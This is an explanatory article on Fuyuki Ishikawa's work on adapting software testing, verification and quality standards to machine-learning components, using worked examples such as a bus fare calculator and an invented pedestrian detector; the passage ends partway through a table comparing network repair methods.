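# Fuyuki Ishikawa on how far conventional software assurance carries over to machine learning

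## Ishikawa's work and the assumptions of conventional software assurance

Software assurance means establishing, and being able to explain to others, that software does what its users need and is dependable enough to release. Fuyuki Ishikawa, a software engineering researcher at the National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo, has spent much of his career on the mathematical and automated parts of that work. Since 2018 he has also asked how much of it still applies when a system contains a learned component, such as a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than from rules an engineer wrote.

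### Career and roles

NII's *Information Systems Architecture Science Research Division* page lists Ishikawa as a professor. He received his doctorate from the University of Tokyo in 2007. NII's *ISHIKAWA Fuyuki*, his entry in a database of research grants, lists him as an assistant professor from that year and an associate professor from 2012. He was still an associate professor in November 2024, when he last updated his research profile, so he was promoted after that.

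Ishikawa's early grants covered contracts between web services, the interpretation of law, and the stepwise refinement of system models. All of them involved writing down a system's obligations to its users and then reasoning about them. Ishikawa, Kobayashi and colleagues called these obligations "promises" in *「約束」を用いた賢く頼れるソフトウェアのつくりかた*, a poster that predates Ishikawa's move to machine learning. The Trustworthy & Smart Software Engineering Lab's *Web Site of Fuyuki Ishikawa & Ishikawa Lab* now gives the focus as formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying systems and proving things about them) and automated test generation, for machine learning systems and for systems that act in the physical world. Autonomous driving is the main application. The key papers on the site include one from 2020, with Alessandro Calò as first author, on generating collisions that a self-driving car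 could have avoided, and one from 2023 by Tsutomu Kobayashi and colleagues, which models a vehicle's safety architecture in the formal language Event-B. From October 2016 to March 2022, Ishikawa was also a group leader in Metamathematics for Systems Design, a project of the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST).

By September 2018 he was chairing MLSE, a new research group on machine learning engineering within the Japan Society for Software Science and Technology. He explained why the group existed in an interview for *機械学習のための新しいソフトウエア工学* (2018), an issue of the institute's magazine, NII Today, about software engineering for machine learning. Libraries and frameworks had made it fairly easy to build something that works, he said, but not to release it as a product and accept liability for it. Software developers had long had a customary sense of how much checking was enough for society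 to accept the result, and the engineers he met were struggling to find one for machine learning. His colleague Nobukazu Yoshioka added in the same issue that more than 70 per cent of participants came from companies.

In the same period, Ishikawa worked with QA4AI, a consortium that writes quality assurance guidelines for AI products. The English paper on the guidelines, which he wrote with ten co-authors, won a best paper award at a software engineering conference in July 2020, according to Trustworthy & Smart Software Engineering Lab's *Awards* page. He still listed MLSE and QA4AI among his activities in December 2023, in Ishikawa (2023), *要求に応じ信頼できるAIを仕立て上げるための"Engineerable AI"技術*, a set of slides on "Engineerable AI", the largest project he has led. Ishikawa was its principal investigator, and it ran under a JST programme from April 2020 to March 2025, by the grant dates in researchmap's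 *石川 冬樹*. JST's summary of the project, *機械学習を用いたシステムの高品質化・実用化を加速する“Engineerable AI”技術の開発*, lists six partner institutions, including the National Cancer Center, and gives autonomous driving and medicine as the two fields for trying out the techniques.

Ishikawa and Hiroshi Maruyama edited *機械学習工学* ("Machine Learning Engineering"), a book that grew out of MLSE and that Kodansha published in July 2022. It has seven other authors, and its nine chapters cover topics a software engineer would expect, such as development, operation, design patterns and quality, as well as AI ethics, intellectual property and contracts. Ishii (2023), who reviewed the book in the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan, found it easy to read in one go, and broad and shallow by design. Ishii recommended it to engineers who have just taken charge of a machine learning system, as a starting point for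 the longer guidelines, which change about once a year.

### A fare calculator, from specification to proof

Knowing the ordinary procedure makes it easier to see what a learned component disrupts. Ishikawa (2024), in *研究紹介*, the NII research profile, illustrates conventional software with a Japanese tax rule: if the customer eats in, calculate the tax at 10 per cent. A bus fare calculator is a similar program, and small enough to follow through every step of the procedure.

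Suppose that a bus company and its contractor agree on three rules. A trip of up to 3 km costs 180 yen. Each further kilometre, or part of one, adds 20 yen. Passengers under 12 pay half. Those three sentences are the specification: an agreed statement, made before building, of what the system must do. For a distance *d* in kilometres the full fare is

*f(d)* = 180 + 20 × max(0, ⌈*d* − 3⌉),

where the half-brackets round up to a whole number, and a child pays *f(d)*/2. An engineer can turn this into code almost line by line.

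The specification also has a commercial role. In the 2018 interview, Ishikawa pointed out that a supplier and customer can discuss what a system for calculating tax or registering employees is worth, agree on a price and sign a contract. Ishikawa and Susumu Tokumoto of Fujitsu Laboratories also write in *機械学習応用システムのテストと検証* (2019), an article on testing and verifying machine learning applications, that conventional development ends when the system meets the agreed specification.

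A specification can itself be wrong. The "promises" poster shows a tool that generates examples from a written specification, in this case for a program that classifies triangles by the lengths *a*, *b* and *c* of their sides. The rule for triangles with three unequal sides requires *a* ≠ *b* and *b* ≠ *c*, but omits *a* ≠ *c*. A generated triangle with sides 6, 4 and 6 is therefore classified as both isosceles and scalene, and the person who wrote the rule notices the mistake at once. (Another example has sides 4, 2 and 1, which cannot form a triangle, because the specification requires only that the lengths not be negative.) Someone who knows what a triangle is can spot the missing condition because the rule is written down.

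In the first footnote of their article, Ishikawa and Tokumoto define testing as running the target on individual inputs and checking the outputs or changes of state. The source of the expected output is called the test oracle. For the fare calculator, the oracle could be the company's printed fare table or a clerk's hand calculation. A 40-year-old travelling 2 km should pay 180 yen, and an eight-year-old travelling 5 km should pay half of 220 yen, or 110 yen. If the program prints anything else, it has a fault. Since engineers usually test small units of a program separately, they also know roughly where to look for the fault.

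Finding the correct output for every input takes a lot of work in ordinary software too, so testers also use easier checks. They can write assertions, which are conditions that must hold whatever the input (no fare is negative, for example), or watch for crashes, such as those caused by trying to use a value that does not exist. Ishikawa and Tokumoto note that such checks often make it worthwhile to run huge numbers of random inputs without working out the correct output for each.

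To decide whether they have enough tests, developers usually look first at coverage, which measures how much of the program the tests have exercised. Branch coverage is the share of the program's branches that at least one test has taken. The fare calculator has two decisions, whether the trip is longer than 3 km and whether the passenger is under 12. The two tests above take both outcomes of each decision, so they reach 100 per cent branch coverage.

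It is also compatible with a bug. If the engineer typed "12 or under" where the specification has "under 12", every twelve-year-old travels at half price, and both tests still pass. Mutation analysis exposes this sort of gap. The tester deliberately plants small faults and counts how many the tests detect. If the tester changes the plus sign in the fare formula to a minus, the eight-year-old's fare drops to 70 yen and the second test fails. If the tester changes "under 12" to "12 or under", both tests pass. The tests have detected one of the two planted faults, and the tester now knows to add a test for a passenger aged exactly 12.

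Even so, nobody can derive the right amount of testing from first principles. Ishikawa and Tokumoto describe much of established practice as empirical. Teams stop testing when the trend in faults found suggests that more testing would not be worthwhile. They test pairs of settings together instead of every possible combination, because experience shows that this finds enough faults. Conventional assurance therefore relies partly on decades of knowledge about how hand-written programs tend to fail.

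Verification, in the same footnote, means using mathematical or logical analysis to find out whether a property holds over a whole range of inputs. Many engineers use the word more loosely, for any check against a specification, including tests. An example of a property that can be verified in the narrower sense is that a longer trip never costs the same passenger less. None of the steps in the calculation (rounding up, multiplying by 20, adding 180 and halving) can reverse the order of two numbers. This proves, without running the program, that the property holds for every age and for all of the infinitely many possible distances.

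But the proof also succeeds for the program that undercharges twelve-year-olds, because their half fare rises with distance too. Verification checks only the properties that someone thought to state. To catch this bug, the engineer would have to try to prove that everyone aged 12 or over pays the full fare, a property that comes directly from the specification.

The fare calculator example makes the conventional method look slightly better than it is. Ishikawa and Tokumoto acknowledge that in ordinary projects, too, it has become harder to judge in advance what is feasible or what will satisfy the customer, and that many teams now work in short cycles of building and feedback. These teams write their specifications in stages, but at the end of each cycle they still have a rule that one person wrote and another can check.

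### Quality beyond correct output

A bus fare calculator that always gives the right answer can still be a bad product. It may take ten seconds to respond, or its code may be so tangled that a fare change takes three months. Engineers use the term quality characteristics for aspects of quality that can be evaluated separately, such as reliability and maintainability. The ISO/IEC 25000 series of standards, known as SQuaRE, defines these characteristics and how to measure them. Fukuzumi (2025), in *ソフトウェア品質における利用時品質モデルのご紹介とAIへの適用の提案*, a talk on applying part of SQuaRE to AI, explains that the 2011 edition of its quality model standard had one model for the product itself and another for quality in use, which concerns how the product affects people once it is in service. For a self-driving car, the newer version of the quality-in-use model covers the driver, the passengers and the company operating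 the vehicle, as well as pedestrians, other cars and the authorities that manage the roads. Some characteristics, such as response time, can be checked with little more than a stopwatch and an agreed limit, but others on Fukuzumi's list, such as trust, are much harder to quantify.

Someone still has to connect test results, proofs and measurements to a decision, and an assurance case is one way to do it. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe or dependable enough for a stated use. For the fare calculator, the top claim might be that no passenger pays more than the published fare. That claim would rest on at least two narrower ones: that the program follows the agreed rules, and that the ticket machine gives it the right age and distance. Tests and proofs of the program support only the first, and the second needs a trial on actual buses. Because the argument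 is explicit, a reviewer can dispute a piece of evidence, or accept the evidence and dispute the step from it to the claim. Ishikawa's 2023 slides name safety arguments as one of his specialities, along with formal methods and test generation.

### Where the rules come from

The steps so far all depend, to different degrees, on somebody having decided what the program should do, but none requires the program to be simple. To train a neural network, engineers set up a network with many adjustable values, called parameters, and collect examples, typically inputs paired with the outputs they want. A training program then compares the network's outputs with the examples and gradually adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, until the engineers accept the result.

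Engineers still write the training program and choose the data, but nobody writes the rules the finished network uses to turn inputs into outputs. In *機械学習システムへのソフトウェア工学の進化*, a poster on adapting software engineering to machine learning, Ishikawa and Yoshioka (2018) say that training data now generate the operating rules that engineers used to write. Ishikawa and Tokumoto call the older method deductive, since it goes from general rules to particular cases, and the newer one inductive. They add that people can hardly understand the resulting parameter values.

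It would make no sense to build the fare calculator this way, because its three rules already exist. Engineers use machine learning for tasks where no one can write adequate rules, such as spotting a pedestrian in a camera image. In the 2018 interview, Ishikawa said the most impressive feature of machine learning is that people can make a working system out of something they cannot put into words. The lack of a specification is therefore usually the reason for using a learned component, not an oversight that a more careful team would have avoided.

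Not everyone would say that the specification is missing. Nakajima, Nakatani and Takizawa (2022), in *AIの品質保証*, an editorial introducing a set of articles on AI quality, describe deep learning as building a program from a "specification" implicitly embedded in the training data. Their quotation marks seem appropriate because, although a data set constrains what the network will do, a customer cannot read through it and object to the third rule, as the bus company can.

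The fare calculator suggests that some steps of assurance depend on the written rules more than others. A tester can measure branch coverage or watch for crashes without seeing the fare table, but needs the table to tell whether 110 yen is the right fare. A proof needs one precisely stated property, which is much less than a complete specification.

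## Why specification-based testing and verification fail for learned components

Ishikawa argued most fully against applying ordinary methods unchanged in an article he wrote with Tokumoto for the January 2019 issue of *Joho Shori*, the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan. They start from the difference already described, that engineers deduce a conventional program from rules, whereas training induces a learned component's behaviour from examples. They then work through the consequences for testing and describe some partial substitutes for the methods that stop working.

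### Accuracy is a poor specification

The contractor who built the fare calculator can show that it follows the three agreed rules. Nobody can write such rules for a camera that spots people waiting at a bus stop, so the bus company and the contractor might agree on an accuracy instead, say 95 per cent. Ishikawa and Tokumoto explain why this is a poor replacement for a specification. Developers cannot estimate in advance what accuracy they will reach, so they cannot honestly promise 95 per cent. They do know it will be below 100 per cent, so someone has to decide how many mistakes users will tolerate, which is also hard to judge.

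In the 2018 interview, Ishikawa said that companies often build a trial version and start the real project if it works, but that the system may then do worse on the real data than on the trial data. The customer can also complain afterwards that the accuracy is too low. He said that cases of "PoC poverty" (PoC is short for proof of concept) were appearing everywhere.

Even when everyone accepts an accuracy figure, it holds only for the test set used to measure it. If 950 of 1,000 test photographs show people in daylight and 50 show people at night, a detector that misses everyone at night can still score 95 per cent. Ishikawa's later work on dividing data into meaningful situations addresses this kind of problem. The 2019 article recommends monitoring the system after release because very different data may appear in use, and cameras, objects and customers' habits change.

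### Failed tests and hidden faults

Testers also need to know the right answer for each input. Sometimes there is no single right answer, as when a robot trained by trial and error has several sensible moves available. For road images the right answer exists, but somebody has to mark every pedestrian by hand. Ishikawa and Tokumoto note that automatic labelling is cheaper but may produce wrong labels.

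I think the more damaging problem arises even when the testers have all the labels they want.

If the fare calculator prints 120 yen where the table has 110, it has a fault. But when a detector expected to be right 95 per cent of the time misses one person, the tester cannot tell from the test alone whether the miss is one of the mistakes already accepted or comes from mislabelled training data or a bug in the training program. A network can also reach reasonable accuracy despite such a bug, so nobody notices it. Ishikawa and Tokumoto conclude that unit testing can no longer catch a mistake early or show roughly where it lies. Mistakes are also hard to fix, since retraining with extra examples may cause new ones that are difficult to foresee.

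The easy checks from ordinary testing, such as looking for crashes, do not help much. A network returns some answer for almost any image, so even huge numbers of random inputs cause hardly any crashes.

Testers of ordinary software also save work by grouping inputs that the program treats alike. The fare calculator runs the same code for trips of 4.2 km and 4.8 km and charges the same fare, so one test covers both. In their 2018 poster, Ishikawa and Yoshioka point out that this reasoning fails for learned components, because very similar inputs can produce different outputs. The extreme cases are adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that change the output. A little noise in an image can cause even a very accurate classifier to misclassify it.

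### Neuron coverage

Two tests gave the fare calculator full branch coverage. A neural network often needs only one, because its code does much the same arithmetic on every input and only the numbers differ. Full branch coverage is therefore easy to reach and shows very little about whether the network behaves correctly.

Neuron coverage is meant to be more informative. A network is made up of many small units called neurons, each of which computes a number from the numbers it receives. A neuron counts as activated if its output passes a chosen threshold, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test has activated. In Ishikawa and Tokumoto's diagram, the tests activate four of nine neurons, so coverage is about 44 per cent. If another image activated three of the remaining five, coverage would rise to about 78 per cent. The idea is that neurons respond to features of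 the input, so tests that activate more neurons should cover more varied features.

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) introduced neuron coverage and argued that it reflects the thoroughness of testing much better than code coverage does. All 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, activated only 57.7 per cent of the neurons in one of their networks and 83.6 per cent in another, which left more room for improvement than branch coverage would suggest. But neuron coverage doesn't measure whether the answers are right, so a network could reach 100 per cent while mislabelling every image.

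The 2019 article is in two minds about it. In the part on generating tests, Ishikawa and Tokumoto treat higher coverage as a contribution to quality, but near the end they write that researchers are still debating whether the measure is adequate. Most of the later evidence is unfavourable:

- *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compares coverage with an estimate of how far an input must change before the network changes its answer. Higher neuron coverage went with slightly lower robustness, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.29.
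- *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) includes a small experiment with 200 test sets of 1,000 images. The measure was a more elaborate one, modelled on a coverage standard from aviation software. Its correlation with the share of adversarial images was −0.54, so test sets with more of these troublesome images tended to have lower coverage.
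- *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compares seven coverage measures with the number of faults that sets of tests found, and concludes that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection.

Some evidence suggests that neuron coverage is still useful. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated an earlier comparison and confirmed that generating tests to raise coverage works less well than using the network's gradients, which show how to change an input to cause an error. However, retraining on the errors found with gradients did not repair the ones found through coverage, so coverage may lead testers to failures that the stronger method misses. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that tests covering more "critical pathways"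 through a network fail more often. That is a different measure, though, and the method behind it links neuron activity to test outcomes, which a tester without an oracle does not have.

Newer measures also have problems. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examine Neural Coverage, a leading measure from 2023 that drops the threshold and measures how widely neurons' outputs vary. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so more testing can reduce the score. The measure's inventors proposed counting a test only if it raises the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In this example, the score is 62.5 if the two smaller values come first and 100 if they come last. In experiments on real networks, the order lowered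 the score by up to 10.42 per cent. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester never knows when to stop.

Kim and colleagues add that researchers have no definitive ground truth for comparing such measures. The studies above use adversarial images, robustness scores and various counts of faults as stand-ins for defects. This problem also comes from the missing specification, because researchers must decide what counts as a fault before they can settle whether a measure finds faults.

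### Comparing outputs without an oracle

When nobody can supply the right answer, a tester can compare the output with that of a pseudo-oracle, which is another program that does the same job, such as an older version or a separate implementation. The two outputs need not match exactly. Ishikawa and Tokumoto suggest defining a distance between them and searching for inputs where it is large. A person then has to work out which program is wrong, if either is. Agreement is weak evidence that the outputs are correct, because two networks trained on the same mislabelled photographs are likely to make the same mistakes.

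Metamorphic testing needs only one program. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, and checks whether it does. The article's example is a shop that uses purchase data to rank products to recommend. If the program ranks a rice cooker first, a kettle second and a toaster third, it is hard to argue that this ranking is correct or incorrect. But if the tester deletes the rice cooker from the purchase data and reruns the program, the kettle should move up to first place and the toaster to second. The tester can repeat this check with any valid purchase data without judging whether the recommendations are good.

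A program that listed the products in alphabetical order would pass every time, so rankings that pass are consistent but could all still be useless. A failure does not prove a fault either. The kettle may have ranked highly because people who bought rice cookers also bought kettles, in which case deleting the rice cooker could correctly change the order of the rest. The expected relation between the two outputs is a small piece of specification, and someone has to justify it.

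Some relations are easier to justify than others. Ishikawa and Tokumoto list a test for self-driving cars that adds rain or fog to a camera image and allows the predicted steering angle to change only within a limit based on the network's average error in training. To test the training program instead, an engineer swaps the colour channels in all the images, trains a new network on them, and checks that the classifications stay the same. A large difference would be a good reason to look for a mistake in the code that ordinary accuracy tests might miss.

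### Proofs about a single image

Verification survives in a narrower form. Take an image *x* and let *N(x)* be the label that the network gives it. An engineer can try to prove that

*N(x′)* = *N(x)* for every image *x′* in which no pixel differs from *x* by more than a small amount *ε*.

Ishikawa and Tokumoto describe two ways to do this. One uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. The engineer uses it to look for an image within the allowed range that gets a different label. If the solver finds one, that image is a counterexample, and if it proves none exists, the property holds.

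The other way, abstract interpretation, calculates with ranges of values. Suppose a tiny network takes two pixels, *a* and *b*, and reports a pedestrian whenever 2*a* − *b* is above zero. The image has *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.3, and each may vary by 0.1. The lowest possible score is 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the highest is 2 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.2. Both are above zero, so the label is the same for every image in the range. In a real network, the calculation passes through many layers, and the ranges are approximate and may be too wide to prove a property that is true.

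Such a proof covers more images than anyone could test, but they are all nearly identical. It does not cover a photograph of someone else, or of the same person after turning round. It also doesn't show that the original label was right. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post, the engineer may still be able to prove that it gives the same wrong label to all the nearly identical images. The bus company wants the camera to spot people, but nobody has specified that property in terms of pixels.

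### The survey of 278 practitioners

Ishikawa and Tokumoto support their case with a survey by MLSE, the research group that Ishikawa chaired. Forty per cent of respondents said that existing thinking about testing and about evaluating and assuring quality would mostly stop working, and that fundamentally different thinking was needed. Ishikawa and Yoshioka (2019) analysed the same survey in English to examine the difficulties that practitioners perceive and their causes.

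Ishikawa, Sugiyama and colleagues describe the survey in *高信頼な機械学習応用システム*, a poster on dependable machine learning systems. The survey ran as a web form in June and July 2018 and received 278 valid responses. The organisers advertised it through MLSE, software engineering groups, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, data scientists' mailing lists and social media. About a third of respondents worked in manufacturing. By job, 34 per cent were in research and development, 26 per cent in software development and only 2 per cent in quality management or assurance.

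The form asked about several stages of development, from decisions with customers to debugging. Apart from "don't know", respondents could choose among four answers:

- Existing thinking mostly stops working, and fundamentally different thinking is needed.
- Existing thinking still applies, but the methods, frameworks and tools are immature.
- Specialised methods, frameworks and tools are already usable to some extent.
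- The usual methods, frameworks and tools are good enough.

The first answer came with a note that "new" thinking could include ideas already proposed but not yet mainstream. Someone who only wanted metamorphic testing to become standard practice could therefore have chosen it, but 60 per cent of respondents did not.

The survey measures what people believed in mid-2018, and many respondents heard about it through MLSE, a group founded because its members thought the old methods had serious problems. Few respondents seem to have had much experience of safety-critical work, since only 16.3 per cent said that safety had been important in their past projects, against 71 per cent for whether people could understand and accept the outputs. *How does Machine Learning Change Software Development Practices?*, by Wan, Xia and colleagues, used a broader sample, with 14 interviews and 342 survey responses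 from 26 countries, and also found significant differences from other software development in testing, requirements, design and process. This makes it less likely that the earlier results were due only to surveying people in Japan or around MLSE, but it is still evidence about practitioners' experience, and finding that practices differ is weaker than finding that a method fails.

### Ordinary software has some of the same problems

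A sceptical software engineer could object that customers have always been vague and oracles have always been hard to produce. Ishikawa and Tokumoto concede much of this in their remarks on short development cycles and rules of thumb, and they add that machine learning engineers had not yet had time to gain comparable experience. Nogayama and Maruyama, who edited the issue in which the article appeared, compare the situation to the software crisis about half a century earlier, when projects ran over budget and produced poor software. They write that engineers overcame that crisis and should be able to overcome the problems with machine learning too.

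More experience would help with questions such as how many tests are enough. It is less likely to supply a missing oracle, which is a harder problem for machine learning than for ordinary software. If a hand-written program plans routes for fifty delivery vans, nobody may know the best plan, but a tester can easily check that the vans visit every address and that none is overloaded. The equivalent check for the camera at the bus stop is whether it has marked every person, and that requires doing the same task for which the company needed machine learning.

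So the objection holds against the strongest version of the claim. In an abstract for a January 2018 workshop, Ishikawa, Imai and colleagues (2018) wrote that conventional software engineering was hardly working at all for machine learning. In the article with Tokumoto, finished that September, Ishikawa made the more defensible claim that existing techniques and practices sometimes do not work.

### Generative models

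The other objection is that the argument is out of date. Its examples have a definite task, such as finding pedestrians, and a score for how often the component succeeds. A large language model can write a poem, summarise a contract or answer a question about bus fares, so it is not obvious what its accuracy would be a percentage of. Ishikawa and Tokumoto noted that researchers had tried almost all the article's techniques on image classifiers, but hardly any on other kinds of network.

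In his research profile of November 2024, Ishikawa extends the basic point to systems built on large language models, which he groups with self-driving cars as cases where it is difficult to write down everything that people want as rules. He adds that the techniques have changed, and so has what it means to meet a need or to be of high quality. The premise about missing rules remains, but the one about accuracy becomes less central. The oracle problem also gets worse. In the AI Quality Management Initiative's casebook *WG2 2025年度 課題対策事例集* (2026), Asei Sugiyama of Citadel AI writes that the biggest challenge in using language models is the difficulty of defining clear criteria for natural-language output.

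Sugiyama then discusses a popular response, which is to have a language model grade the output. In the 2019 article's terms, the grader is a kind of pseudo-oracle, and it has the same weakness because the two models may share a mistake. Ishikawa makes a related point about AI as a software development tool in the 2024 profile. He writes that developers cannot meet their responsibility for a product just by having one AI inspect another and trusting the result because both are impressive. They need to understand the results and give feedback. He is happy to let AI do the searching, and his own research generates tests and repairs using evolutionary computation, which tries many candidates and keeps improving the better ones. But somebody must first define a good score for the search to use.

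The lack of a single task is also a bigger problem for the model than for many of the products built on it. If the bus company uses a language model in a chatbot and a parent asks what an eight-year-old pays for a 5 km trip, the answer should be 110 yen, and the fare table is still the oracle. A tester can rephrase the question in a hundred ways and check that the amount stays the same. But the company has no similar reference for checking whether the reply was helpful and polite.

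## Requirements and quality measures built on data

People can say which pedestrians a camera must not miss, and roughly how often it may fail on the rest, even though nobody can write rules for recognising a pedestrian. Since 2019, Ishikawa and his co-authors have tried to turn such statements into requirements that engineers can measure, and to adjust trained networks until they meet the requirements.

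### Counting functions when there is only one

Kuwajima and Ishikawa (2019), in *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, looked through the counts used in SQuaRE's quality measures for ones that stop making sense for machine learning. Hiroshi Kuwajima worked at DENSO, a car parts maker.

One measure that did not carry over was functional completeness, which compares the number of missing functions with the number specified. The fare calculator has three rules, so if the contractor forgets the half fare for children, one function out of three is missing. A pedestrian detector has a single function, "detect pedestrians", specified only by a large data set. It succeeds on some images and fails on others, so the number of missing functions is neither zero nor one. Kuwajima and Ishikawa call this a large fuzzy function. The same problem affects SQuaRE's other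 counts of successful functions, tasks and contexts of use.

Kuwajima and Ishikawa's first extension, A1, is to split the data set into partitions that each represent one meaningful situation, such as a certain type of pedestrian in certain weather, and to evaluate the component on each partition separately. They stress that the split depends on the application and needs people who know the field.

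Extension A2 treats collecting training data as part of design, collecting test data as part of setting requirements, and operational data as evidence of how people use the system. Including a rainy-night partition in the test set therefore sets a requirement, which developers try to meet by including rainy-night images in the training set. If the operational data contain many cyclists and the test set has none, the requirements were incomplete.

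Extension A3 deals with uncertainty. A detector can find one person on a rainy night and miss the next, so nobody can simply mark the rainy-night partition as working. Kuwajima and Ishikawa suggest reporting indices such as bias and variance with every measure, but leave the details open.

### An invented pedestrian detector

In an invented example, a test set has 10,000 images with one pedestrian in each. Recall is the share of those pedestrians that the detector finds.

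| Situation | Images | Pedestrians found | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,600 | 9,312 | 97% | 96.7–97.3% |
| Rainy night | 400 | 240 | 60% | 55–65% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,552 | 95.5% | 95.1–95.9% |

This detector would satisfy a contract that asked for 95 per cent overall, and it misses four people in ten on rainy nights.

The intervals come from the usual approximation for a proportion *p* measured on *n* images,

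*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For the 400 night images, the margin is about 5 percentage points. With only 40 it would be about 15, and the interval would run from 45 to 75 per cent, so the engineers could not tell whether the detector misses a quarter of the people or more than half. Even these figures assume that the images are independent, and 400 consecutive frames from one drive would provide much less information.

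Finer requirements therefore need more data. Estimating a recall of 60 per cent to within 5 percentage points takes about 370 images per partition. Three kinds of weather, two of lighting, three distances and four types of pedestrian make 72 partitions, which together need more than 26,000 images. Ordinary driving will produce images for the rare partitions very slowly.

Partitions make it possible to count functions again, but the count is easy to manipulate. If the requirement is 90 per cent recall in every partition, one of the two functions in the table is missing and the detector is 50 per cent complete. Dividing the daytime images into nine partitions that all pass would raise completeness to 90 per cent, although the network is the same. The percentage therefore means little without the list of partitions.

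### The other extensions and ISO/IEC 25059

Extensions A4 to A8 cover qualities that engineers had no established way to measure in neural networks in 2019: the ability to monitor a component, its resistance to adversarial examples, its independence from the components around it, the training time a change to it will need, and its complexity. The problem is clearest with complexity, which SQuaRE measures by counting independent paths through the code. A neural network has only one such path, so every network gets the same score. Kuwajima and Ishikawa propose looking at both the size of the network and how erratically it behaves.

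They also compared SQuaRE with the ethics guidelines that a European Commission expert group published in April 2019, and found that it did not cover most of them. They added risks to human autonomy (B1), a broader notion of usability that includes control and explanation (B2), risks from unfair bias (B3), and privacy (B4).

ISO and IEC published a quality model for AI systems, ISO/IEC 25059, in 2023. Its "user controllability" and "transparency" are close to B2, and its "societal and ethical risk mitigation" covers much of B1 and B3. The standard puts robustness under reliability, whereas Kuwajima and Ishikawa put it under maintainability. The standard overlaps less with A1 to A3. Its treatment of functional correctness allows for systems that are sometimes wrong, but evaluators still have to decide which situations to examine.

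### Agreeing on requirements after seeing evidence

Nobody can know in advance whether 90 per cent on rainy nights is achievable, so a fixed acceptance criterion is risky for both sides. In *Evidence-driven Requirements Engineering for Uncertainty of Machine Learning-based Systems*, Ishikawa and Matsuno (2020) named the alternative, in which requirements and experimental results develop together.

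For the invented detector, the team would first list the errors that matter and set provisional targets. A trial would then reveal the 60 per cent. The customer and the developers could pay for more night images, try to change the network, use the detector only in daylight, or accept a lower figure because another sensor covers the gap. After release they would monitor the results and reopen the agreement if conditions changed. This is slower than signing off a single number, and the customer has to stay involved as long as the system runs.

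*細やかな要求に応じて安全なAIを仕立て上げる eAIプロジェクト*, a poster by Ishikawa, Arcaini and Yoshioka on adapting AI to detailed safety requirements, includes a table that could support such a negotiation. Each row lists a type of error, the scene, the hazard, a risk level, the AI's measured performance and a verdict on whether that performance is acceptable. The first row covers mistaking a pedestrian in front of the car for a motorcyclist. The engineers therefore still write down in advance which mistakes the AI should avoid, but they do not have to explain how to recognise a pedestrian.

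The QA4AI guidelines take a wider view, with five headings: data integrity, model robustness, system quality, process agility and customer expectation. Customer expectation differs from the other four because higher expectations make the product harder to get right. A team can respond by improving the product or by explaining its limits. Fujii, Hamada and colleagues (2020) presented the guidelines to English readers in *Guidelines for Quality Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Artificial Intelligence*.

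The guidelines have since grown to cover generative AI. *LLMを搭載したプロダクトの品質保証の模索と学び* (2025), a talk by the quality assurance team at the software company SmartHR on products with language models, lists the April 2025 edition as a reference. According to the AI Quality Management Initiative's casebook, the criteria range from the accuracy of answers to ethics, which is extremely hard to quantify. Partitions help with accuracy, since a team can score a chatbot separately on fares, refunds and lost property. They do not help much with ethics until somebody decides what counts as a failure.

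### Engineerable AI

Engineerable AI was an attempt to make detailed requirements achievable. In his December 2023 slides, Ishikawa wrote that safety and trust are difficult to achieve with average performance alone, such as "at least 85 per cent correct". He saw two obstacles: deep learning needs a lot of data (at least 100,000 examples, by his estimate), and engineers struggle to improve performance in one chosen situation.

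The medical side of the project worked on the shortage of data. Kenji Suzuki's group in Tokyo trained networks to judge how closely part of an image resembles a model image of a lesion, a task they can learn from only about 100 examples. According to the project's final report, its systems missed over 50 per cent fewer rare, atypical lesions than existing AI in two major types of cancer.

For driving, the project concentrated on repair, which means changing a trained network, or its output, to remove chosen errors while avoiding new ones. Retraining changes millions of parameters, so it can cause failures in cases the network used to handle, called regressions. An average can hide them. If retraining raised the invented detector's recall by one point by day (96 more people found) and lowered it by 20 points on rainy nights (80 fewer), overall recall would still rise from 95.5 to 95.7 per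 cent.

### How NeuRecover repairs a network

*NeuRecover* (Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2022), a collaboration between Fujitsu and Ishikawa, describes a two-step repair method. Both steps come from tools that fix ordinary programs.

The first is to find the weights to change. Weights are the parameters that control how strongly one neuron affects the next. NeuRecover compares the network at the end of training with the same network one pass through the data earlier. Some images have gone from right to wrong in that time, and others from wrong to right. The method selects

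*W* = (*B*₋ ∩ *F*₋ ∩ *D*) \ (*B*₊ ∩ *F*₊).

*D* is the set of weights that changed most, *B* the set to which the error is most sensitive, and *F* the set that carries the largest signals. The minus sign refers to images that got worse and the plus sign to images that got better. NeuRecover selects weights that changed a lot and strongly affect the newly wrong images, leaving out any that strongly affect the newly right ones.

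The second step is to search for better values. Two hundred candidate settings move towards the best settings found so far, for up to 100 rounds. A candidate scores higher for fixing target errors and for keeping correct answers correct, and engineers can make the second count for more. The method checks for damage using the correct answers that are closest to being wrong.

Tokui and colleagues tested this on photographs of cats that a network had mistaken for dogs. With one standard network, there were about 339 such errors and 8,088 correct answers:

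| Method | Target errors repaired | Correct answers broken | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRecover | 4.6% | 0.5% | +0.3 points |
| Arachne, an earlier repair method | 33.2% | 3.7% | −1.0 points |
| Retraining | 17.3% | 4.9% | +1.2 points |

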